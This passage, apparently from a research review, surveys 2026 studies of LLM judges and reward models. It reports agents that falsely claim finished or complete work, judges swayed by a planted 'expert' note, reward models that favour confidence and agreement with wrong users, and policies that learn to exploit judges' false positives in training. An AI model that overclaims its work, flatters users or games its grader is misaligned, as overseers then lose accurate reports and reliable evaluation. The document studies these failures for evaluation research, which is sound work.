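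When Advani deleted the agent's closing message, four of the five judges improved, but not by much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.58 to 0.64, the best result in the study, and GPT-4o from 0.49 to 0.52. Removing everything the agent had written, and leaving only the user's requests and the tool calls and results, helped no more. Confident endings explain some of the errors, but these judges also couldn't tell from the tool results whether the job was done.

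Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54. That test is weak evidence about credulity, because it compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures and included no real successes. The agent had failed its task in every case, so a judge that correctly answered "no" each time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

### Why word counts did better

Simple text classifiers scored much higher than the judges. They count the words and word pairs in a run and learn from labelled runs which ones go with false success. On tasks outside their training data they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and the one Advani timed takes about a millisecond per run. Their advantage is the training, because a classifier can learn from the labels that "successfully" is a warning sign in this particular collection, while an LLM judge treats the word as evidence of success.

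The labels also make classification easier than it looks. Advani defined false successes by their phrases of completion, so every one contains such a phrase, whereas a real success can end in any words. Advani checked for this in several ways. Human annotators agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels, though the sample left out the unclear cases. Hiding the 30 most informative words or phrases from one classifier barely changed its score, and a classifier trained without closing messages did almost as well as one trained only on them (0.92 against 0.93).

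These last two checks don't rule out another shortcut, recognising the domain. Telecom supplies 44% of the successful runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes, so a rule that labels every telecom run a success and every other run a false success would have an AUROC of about 0.71. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.66 to 0.70, not far above the best judge. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one of these classifiers recovered to 0.83.

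Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes if a classifier picked the runs and 13% if the best judge did. The comparison is unfair to the judge because the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Reviewing 10% of the runs in the judge's test could find at most about 22% of the false successes, even if the judge ranked the runs perfectly.

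Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, built a detector that reads the agent's hidden states rather than its words while it works. On three small open models, its AUROC was on average 0.086 higher than that of the best LLM judge. When the detector signalled a risk, the system prompted the agent to review its own record, and false reports of completion fell by 40.6%. The failures all came from tasks that were impossible by design, such as reading a file that wasn't there, so it's unclear how well the detector would work on ordinary failures.

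### How often frontier agents overclaim

Many false reports are about partly finished work. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the main repository, while the request it was working on was linked to a contributor's separate copy. A judge that saw the passing tests would have good reason to believe the report. In that study, 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated the success of the task.

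Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured whether an agent did the reading it reports, which is narrower and easier to establish. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each job had between 100 and 519 files, few enough to fit in the model's context window. In the prompt, they asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Nothing was broken or missing, and no instruction encouraged the agent to hide anything.

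A program checked each run's tool calls and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. An LLM judge then read the agent's report alongside the list of untouched files and classified what the report claimed. This task is much easier than the one Advani set, because the judge doesn't have to work out which files the agent never touched.

By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. When reporting on those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8%, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. Claude Opus 5 gave misleading reports in the smallest share of its incomplete runs (59%), and GPT-5.6-luna in the largest (96%). All of Opus 5's misleading reports contained explicit false claims, while Grok-4.6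 made few such claims but left the gap unmentioned in 66% of its incomplete runs.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was partial.

Six of the models then repeated the jobs in two conditions, one requiring them to delegate to subagents (further copies of a model that take on part of the work) and the other forbidding it. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 30%.

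These rates are probably higher than they would be on easier work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may bias the results against that model.

When judges have to find overclaims themselves, the measured rate depends heavily on the judge. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges assessed 1,602 agent runs on real scientific requests, and overclaiming was the fault they reported most often. At least one judge reported it in 54.4% of runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%.

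### What a judge gains from the full record

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk to measure what a judge misses when it reads only the agent's reply. A script handles each request correctly in six steps, including checking that the customer is eligible and issuing the refund. Mohammadi then introduced one fault at a time, such as a skipped eligibility check, and gave judges both the correct and the faulty runs.

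Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it saw was identical, so it wasn't detecting the faults. With the full log and an instruction to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

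The judge with the full log checked the agent's actions thoroughly but hardly checked what the agent told the customer. When an otherwise correct reply included an invented promise to the customer, the judge caught only 9 of 50 cases. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases combined.

Mohammadi's judge probably did much better on actions than Advani's judges because its task was simpler. Its prompt contained a short written procedure, and each faulty run had a single fault, while the tau2-bench failures come from varied conversations. Judges also do well on some realistic tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge on each of five sets of smartphone tasks correctly judged 88–95% of runs. In some of the errors, judges rejected finished work because the change wasn't visible on the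 screen.

A judge with tools, often called an agent-as-a-judge, can query the database, open the files or run the tests to check what the record doesn't show. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks, restored the final state of the files, database or office document where there was one, and let judges inspect it. For search tasks, the judges could use the web. Tools raised the average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of runs labelled positive that really are, and recall, the share of truly positive runs that the judge finds.) Only two models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, served as judges with tools.

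### One false note from an expert

Access to evidence helps only if the judge bases its verdict on it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four tool-using judges on five datasets: three from AJ-Bench, one of command-line tasks and one of repairs to real software. Each judge assessed each run three times, and the majority result became its verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with one sentence added to the judge's standing instructions, saying that an expert had reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite of the judge's original verdict.

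| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |

Brown and colleagues report that adding the note costs judges up to 40% of their correct verdicts, which matches Opus 4.7's average with datasets weighted equally. Results for individual judges and datasets range from 3% (Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs) to 77% (Qwen3-235B on database tasks, 36 of 47 verdicts). The judge that was most accurate without the note was the least accurate with it, so a developer choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked the judge that defers most.

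All four judges changed their verdicts more often when the first verdict had been wrong, so the evidence still had some influence on them. The rates include some changes that would have happened by chance. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces these, but Brown and colleagues don't subtract a repetition rate as Lukassen and colleagues do. This matters most for small effects, such as the 8% of correct verdicts that changed after a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run.

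### Three ways of giving in

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's work without the note and sort the failures into three types.

In *over-trust*, the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then drops it. One judge had to check whether 200 customer records had been transferred into a database. It found all 200 and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the run in deference to the expert. Over-trust accounted for 67–75% of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts.

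*Hallucination* means that the judge invents a reason to agree with the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, but then decided that the work was in a backup folder and that the real check would look elsewhere. The judge's own commands had shown that the folder was the right one.

In *under-investigation*, the judge stops checking too early. An agent was supposed to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note that praised the work, it stopped at the small table and gave 95. Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B had more failures of the last two types than the Claude judges.

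Three people independently classified 97 of the overturned verdicts and also found over-trust to be the most common type, at 73%. The panel agreed with their majority label in 74% of cases but labeled hallucination too often, in 26 cases compared with the annotators' 9.

The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to give in on runs where they spent more turns investigating, while the other two judges were less likely to. The extra investigation may not be the cause, since hard cases probably take longer and leave more room for doubt.

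### Which notes work, and what weakens them

To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 judge failed runs by marking which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained. They then added a note about the errors and measured what share of the previously unmarked kinds the judge now marked. These marks have no answer key, so the figures measure how much the note changed the judge's marks, not how often the judge was wrong.

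Asserting that the errors existed had the largest effect. A note that an expert had found them led the judge to mark 46–65% of the remaining kinds of error, while a note that only asked it to check for them led it to mark 22–24%. The share marked also varied with the stated source, from 80% for an expert to 62% with no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for another LLM judge. It also fell as the wording became less certain, from 62% for "definitely" to 41% for "likely" and 22% for "possibly". These judges can check the facts, but they still give more weight to experts and to confident wording, much as text-only judges do.

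Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The best was a one-line warning that any earlier review in the input might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. It cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. For a judge that is right 75% of the time without a note, these rates give an accuracy of about 69% with the note alone and 74% with the warning added, so the warning helps overall. A set of written rules drawn from the judge's past runs did nearly as well (18% to 8%). Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion (18% to 16%) and adding a second pass to review its rejections barely helped. The warning and the rules had an advantage because they were written with knowledge of what kind of note was coming. None of the four remedies made the judge commit to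 a verdict before it saw the note, which would be the obvious defence against over-trust.

The experiment differs from false success in two ways. First, the note was in the judge's instructions, which a judge has good reason to trust, rather than in the agent's own report. When the researchers moved it into the record of the run, as one of the agent's messages, its effect on the error marks fell from 77% to 43%. Repeating it 25 times through the record did not strengthen the effect. Second, the note cited an expert even when it was in the record, so the study doesn't show how much a tool-using judge would trust an agent's plain statement that it has finished.

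Second, it was usually easier to make judges reject good work than accept bad work. On database tasks, a false note of failure overturned 61% of correct passes, while a false note of success overturned 34% of correct rejections. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% and 36% respectively. A policy in training gains only when the judge accepts bad work, so false notes of success are the ones that matter for reward hacking. They overturned between 5% of correct rejections on command-line tasks and 36% on software repairs.

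## Reward models trained on preferences: stated confidence and agreement

If raters tend to prefer confident or agreeable answers, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score such answers higher, and a policy trained on those scores can learn to produce them. Researchers can look for this preference in the answers raters chose, in the rewards for different wordings of the same answer, and in how a policy's wording changes during training.

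### Hedges in ratings, rewards and trained models

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the comparisons used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, though the models they used are now long out of date. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favour of emphasis. However, the texts differed in content, so the hedged ones may have been worse in other ways.

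The test of the reward model controls for most of that. The researchers had it score replies to questions about capital cities, built from 30 common phrasings such as "I think it's". Plain replies got an average reward of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain reply is preferred, a far stronger preference than the raters showed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the raters read whole texts that included a hedge, while the test replies contained little else.

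Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families before and after preference training. The earlier versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the later ones did the reverse. Only the GPT-3 comparison included a model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but not preference training, so for LLaMA-2 the change could have come from either stage.

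### A confidence score on the same answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence scores instead of verbal hedges. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer of each pair is marked as better, and added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10. They attached a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When comparing two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even if the answer was the one marked as worse. When the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

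A policy gets the highest reward from such a reward model by stating high confidence every time. Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to the reward for use with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model R on answers with scores attached. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the quantity to minimise is

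loss = −log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

The first term shrinks as the reward model gives a higher reward for high confidence on the better answer, and the second term shrinks as it gives a higher reward for low confidence on the worse answer.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence score from the policy's answer, obtains a reward r̂ for what remains, and compares r̂ with a running average Δ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence s rescaled to between 0 and 1, the policy receives

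r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%. Stating high confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average.

Neither method checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M relies on the raters' preferences and PPO-C on the reward model's scores, so if the reward model scores a falsehood highly, PPO-C rewards the policy for stating it confidently. PPO-C's adjustment is also linear in s, so a policy maximizes its expected reward by stating 0 or 10, depending on whether its answer is likely to score above the average. This gives a policy that is 70% sure no incentive to report 70% confidence.

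The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answered directly, without written reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | AUROC | accuracy | TruthfulQA: calibration error | AUROC | accuracy |
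|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 20.8 | 0.59 | 71.8% | 46.1 | 0.55 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 0.58 | 76.4% | 42.5 | 0.54 | 46.5% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 22.2 | 0.51 | 77.5% | 54.8 | 0.52 | 44.1% |
| PPO-M | 12.1 | 0.56 | 77.1% | 39.9 | 0.58 | 47.0% |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 0.58 | 77.0% | 34.9 | 0.49 | 44.6% |

Leng and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell on four of the six datasets, partly because accuracy rose. For Mistral-7B, it rose on five of the six, by less than two points each time. Calibration worsens much more clearly in the third row of the table, where some of the answers graded by the unchanged reward model included a confidence score. A policy probably learns to overstate its confidence mainly when the reward depends partly on the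 confidence it states.

Both remedies reduced calibration error without much loss of accuracy, but AUROC barely changed. The policies mostly learned to state less confidence overall rather than to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Leng and colleagues got better results on both measures with a version for direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. On CommonsenseQA, this version cut a Mistral model's calibration error from 17.7 points to 5.1 and raised its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.62.

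### Reward models since 2024

Newer reward models still penalise hedges, as LLM judges do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested the OpenAssistant model and four recent ones that score near the top of a standard leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Fein and colleagues argue that reward models should score the hedged wrong answer higher, because an error with a warning does less harm than one without.

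They then tried to remove the penalty from inside the reward model. They averaged the model's hidden states for hedged answers and for flat ones, took the difference as a direction p (scaled to length 1), and subtracted from each new hidden state h the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, this reduced the penalty in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%. After the change, a model still scored the flat version above the hedged one when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but scored the hedged version higher when it had ranked them wrongly.

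Stated confidence was harder to correct for. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers, recorded which label each model rewarded most, and measured how well that label correlated with the answer's correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model's preference for confidence evidently contained some information about which answers were right, and the correction removed that information along with the bias.

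A biased reward model doesn't always produce a more confident policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the reward models that penalise hedges. After 600 steps, the Llama model's average stated confidence was no higher than before. It had already been through post-training, so it may have become overconfident earlier, but the result is still evidence against the view that preference training automatically causes overconfidence.

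When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty at its strongest setting, average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170 and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open factual questions but stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. A developer who checked only the length of the answers would have considered the penalty a success.

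### How optimization amplifies a small preference for agreement

An answer can also please a rater by agreeing with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. The paper measures how often the policy agrees with the user, using only prompts in which the user's view is false.

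Current reward models reward agreement with users who are wrong. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then gave the user's answer the highest reward in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction from the hidden state didn't solve this, because it also made the models less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right.

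Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when a policy is optimized against a reward of this kind. If β stands for the strength of optimization (a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model means a larger β), the ideal result gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the learned reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

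Now let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over those answers, and m₀ its average over the answers that correct the user. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices gives agreement an advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. For simplicity, let every agreeing answer have a reward of 0.20 and every correction a reward of 0. At β = 5, m₁ is 2.73, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.52, so the share of agreeing answers rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.73 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, to 54%. The table gives this share for other cases.

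| Strength of optimization (β) | Start at 30%, raters favour agreement 55:45 | Start at 1%, raters favour agreement 55:45 | Start at 30%, raters favour correction 55:45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% | 5% |

The first column shows how a slight bias among raters can become a strong tendency in the policy. The second shows that a model that initially almost never agrees with the false claim changes little, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. In the third, the same optimization makes the policy more truthful. A β of 10 is not extreme, since Lamparth and colleagues' penalty of 0.02 corresponds to a β of 50 in this notation. However, a run of 600 steps may not reach the ideal result.

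In practice, rewards vary from answer to answer, so the kind of answer raters choose more often can still have the lower average reward. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is much better. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so mild optimization reduces agreement. Strong optimization can instead increase it if a few agreeing answers have very high rewards.

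Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't imply that preference training increases sycophancy on average, since the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

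They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent any increase, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀). In the example it is 0.20, which equals the advantage that the raters gave to agreement. They have not trained a model with this penalty. Applying it would require a detector that can recognise both a false belief and an answer that endorses it, and a policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

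### Evidence that most sycophancy comes from elsewhere

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test, SycEval, measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues back. A second measures how often the model sides with an opinion the user has expressed, where 50% is neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

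| Test | Model | Pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
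| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning produce most of the sycophancy. For personal advice, the jump at supervised fine-tuning is hard to explain any other way.

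Their analysis of the training data is less convincing. They scored training examples along a direction in each model's hidden states that corresponds to sycophancy, and examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about equally high on average. Because supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, they argue that it contributes more. But preference training works on the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, and the effect of that difference is hard to judge from the number of examples. In all three model families, the chosen answers scored higher.

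Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Some of the sycophancy that appears at the supervised stage may therefore have come from those models' preference training. To check, the researchers scored a set of human-written texts, which scored lower than the data from either stage.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to rate how far answers from three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs, less in 24.9%, and equally in the rest. The figures for more and less agreement were 28.4% and 19.8% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies,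 and 15.8% and 14.3% in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

Much of this preference for agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, its advantage was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure to agree wrongly depends on the claims in the data, who compares the answers, and what they are told to do.

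Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference as weak, but a weak preference in the data can still have a large effect. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 55% in the worked example. A reward model may also learn from cases with valid claims that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with false claims. The audit can't show whether this happens, because they did not train a model on the data.

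Researchers trained policies against LLM judges using 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. A model wrote two rubrics for each value, one promoting it and one promoting its opposite. The rubric promoting social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 10 steps of GRPO, policies trained for the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained for the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. With 20 values chosen at random, the direction varied.

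### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them separately in 13 versions of open models. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the model answered. In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

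Every pre-trained model deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training barely changed how the models ranked sources. But when the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers. The final versions dropped more than half of the answers they had been unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most sure of. A study will therefore trace sycophancy to pre-training if it measures deference to claims in the prompt, and to later stages if it measures giving in to objections.

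How often a model changes its answer is also an ambiguous measure, because it depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a pre-trained model favours the right answer over a certain wrong one by 3 to 1, and after further training favours it by 50 to 1. If a user's claim multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 5, the pre-trained model changes its answer, while the trained one still favours the right answer by 10 to 1. Only the pre-trained model looks sycophantic, although the claim influenced both equally. Yao and colleagues found that later training did make models hold their answers much more firmly, so a falling rate of changed answers doesn't show that users' claims influence a model less.

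This could help explain why Yang and colleagues' pre-trained models gave up correct answers most often, while Yao and colleagues' mostly kept theirs. In SycEval, users also add reasons and citations over four rounds, and an LLM judges the replies. Yao and colleagues used a single objection without reasons and read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to each option.

How large the effect of preference training looks also depends on the scale. On the opinion test, the share of cases in which Tülu 3 did not side with the user fell by nearly half during preference training, from 15.2% to 8.0%. The same change looks small as a ratio of scores, because the model already had 92% of its preference-trained score after supervised fine-tuning. The test also provides little evidence about Shapira and colleagues' theory, because it counts agreement on matters of opinion, where the user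 isn't necessarily wrong. An average over many prompts can also hide the effect if training makes a policy more sycophantic on some prompts and less so on others.

Yang's and Yao's results agree where they measured the same kind of behaviour in related models. Both found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in when the user objected, but made OLMo (version 3 in one study, version 2 in the other) more likely to do so. Shapira and colleagues' formula allows for either outcome, since the direction depends on whether agreement or correction earns the higher reward.

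## How a policy in training finds and enlarges a judge's errors

Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the ideal result of training on a fixed reward. A real run samples a limited number of answers from the policy and can reinforce only those. A judge may therefore have many flaws that the policy never exploits, and a developer would like to know in advance which ones it will exploit.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

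A flaw earns rewards in training only if the policy writes something that triggers it and the judge accepts the result. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get a number they call exposure. If a training step has N responses, the policy produces a pattern with probability p, and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern with probability FPR, then

exposure = N × p × FPR

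This is the number of rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step when training starts.

Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO on 32 mathematics problems per step and eight answers to each, so N is 256. In one run, the policy produced two patterns that claim the answer is correct without giving one. Pattern A appeared in 2.13% of responses, or about 5.5 times per step, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. Pattern B appeared in 0.59% of responses, or about 1.5 times per step, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited A first, by step 60, although testing the judge alone would have suggested that B was the greater risk.

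The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each of the seven judges had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. The researchers tested 14 patterns already known to fool such judges, ranging from stray symbols to text that imitates a verdict. The policy hardly ever produced these patterns on its own. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step for them. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by the patterns. They set each pattern's share of the examples at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, regardless of its false-positive rate, to separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from that of its false-positive rate.

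A pattern counted as exploited once the share of outputs that contained it, were wrong and were still accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the starting frequency. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the 12 runs, the highest starting frequency in 2, and neither in 5.

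Exposure also roughly predicted when a pattern would take hold. The first exploited patterns had each been rewarded a few hundred times before they took hold, so a pattern with twice the exposure needed about half as many steps. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

Because a quarter of the training data is a lot to contaminate, Lyu and colleagues ran six more runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one pattern and one of the two factors predicted the other, and they recorded these predictions before training. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern to be exploited in three of the four runs,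 and the false-positive rate in none. Blocking the previously exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

Accuracy on the policy's normal answers was a poor predictor of which judge the policy would exploit. One judge graded 97.9% of these answers correctly and another 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge had been fine-tuned from the other and had become much more likely to accept two of the patterns. Normal answers contain almost none of these patterns, so testing accuracy on them cannot reveal the problem.

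Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because the policy it describes soon changes. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern later replaced the first. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average, and once nearly all the answers in a group use pattern A, the average acceptance rate approaches A's 61%. Pattern B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, then beats that average, so GRPO reinforces it as long as the policy still produces it occasionally.

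Because of the fine-tuning, this tests what happens once a policy produces a pattern, not how likely it is to start. Some policies do start on their own. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase with no answer after it, and another study in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. They also report on biases that researchers planted in judges, the method of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

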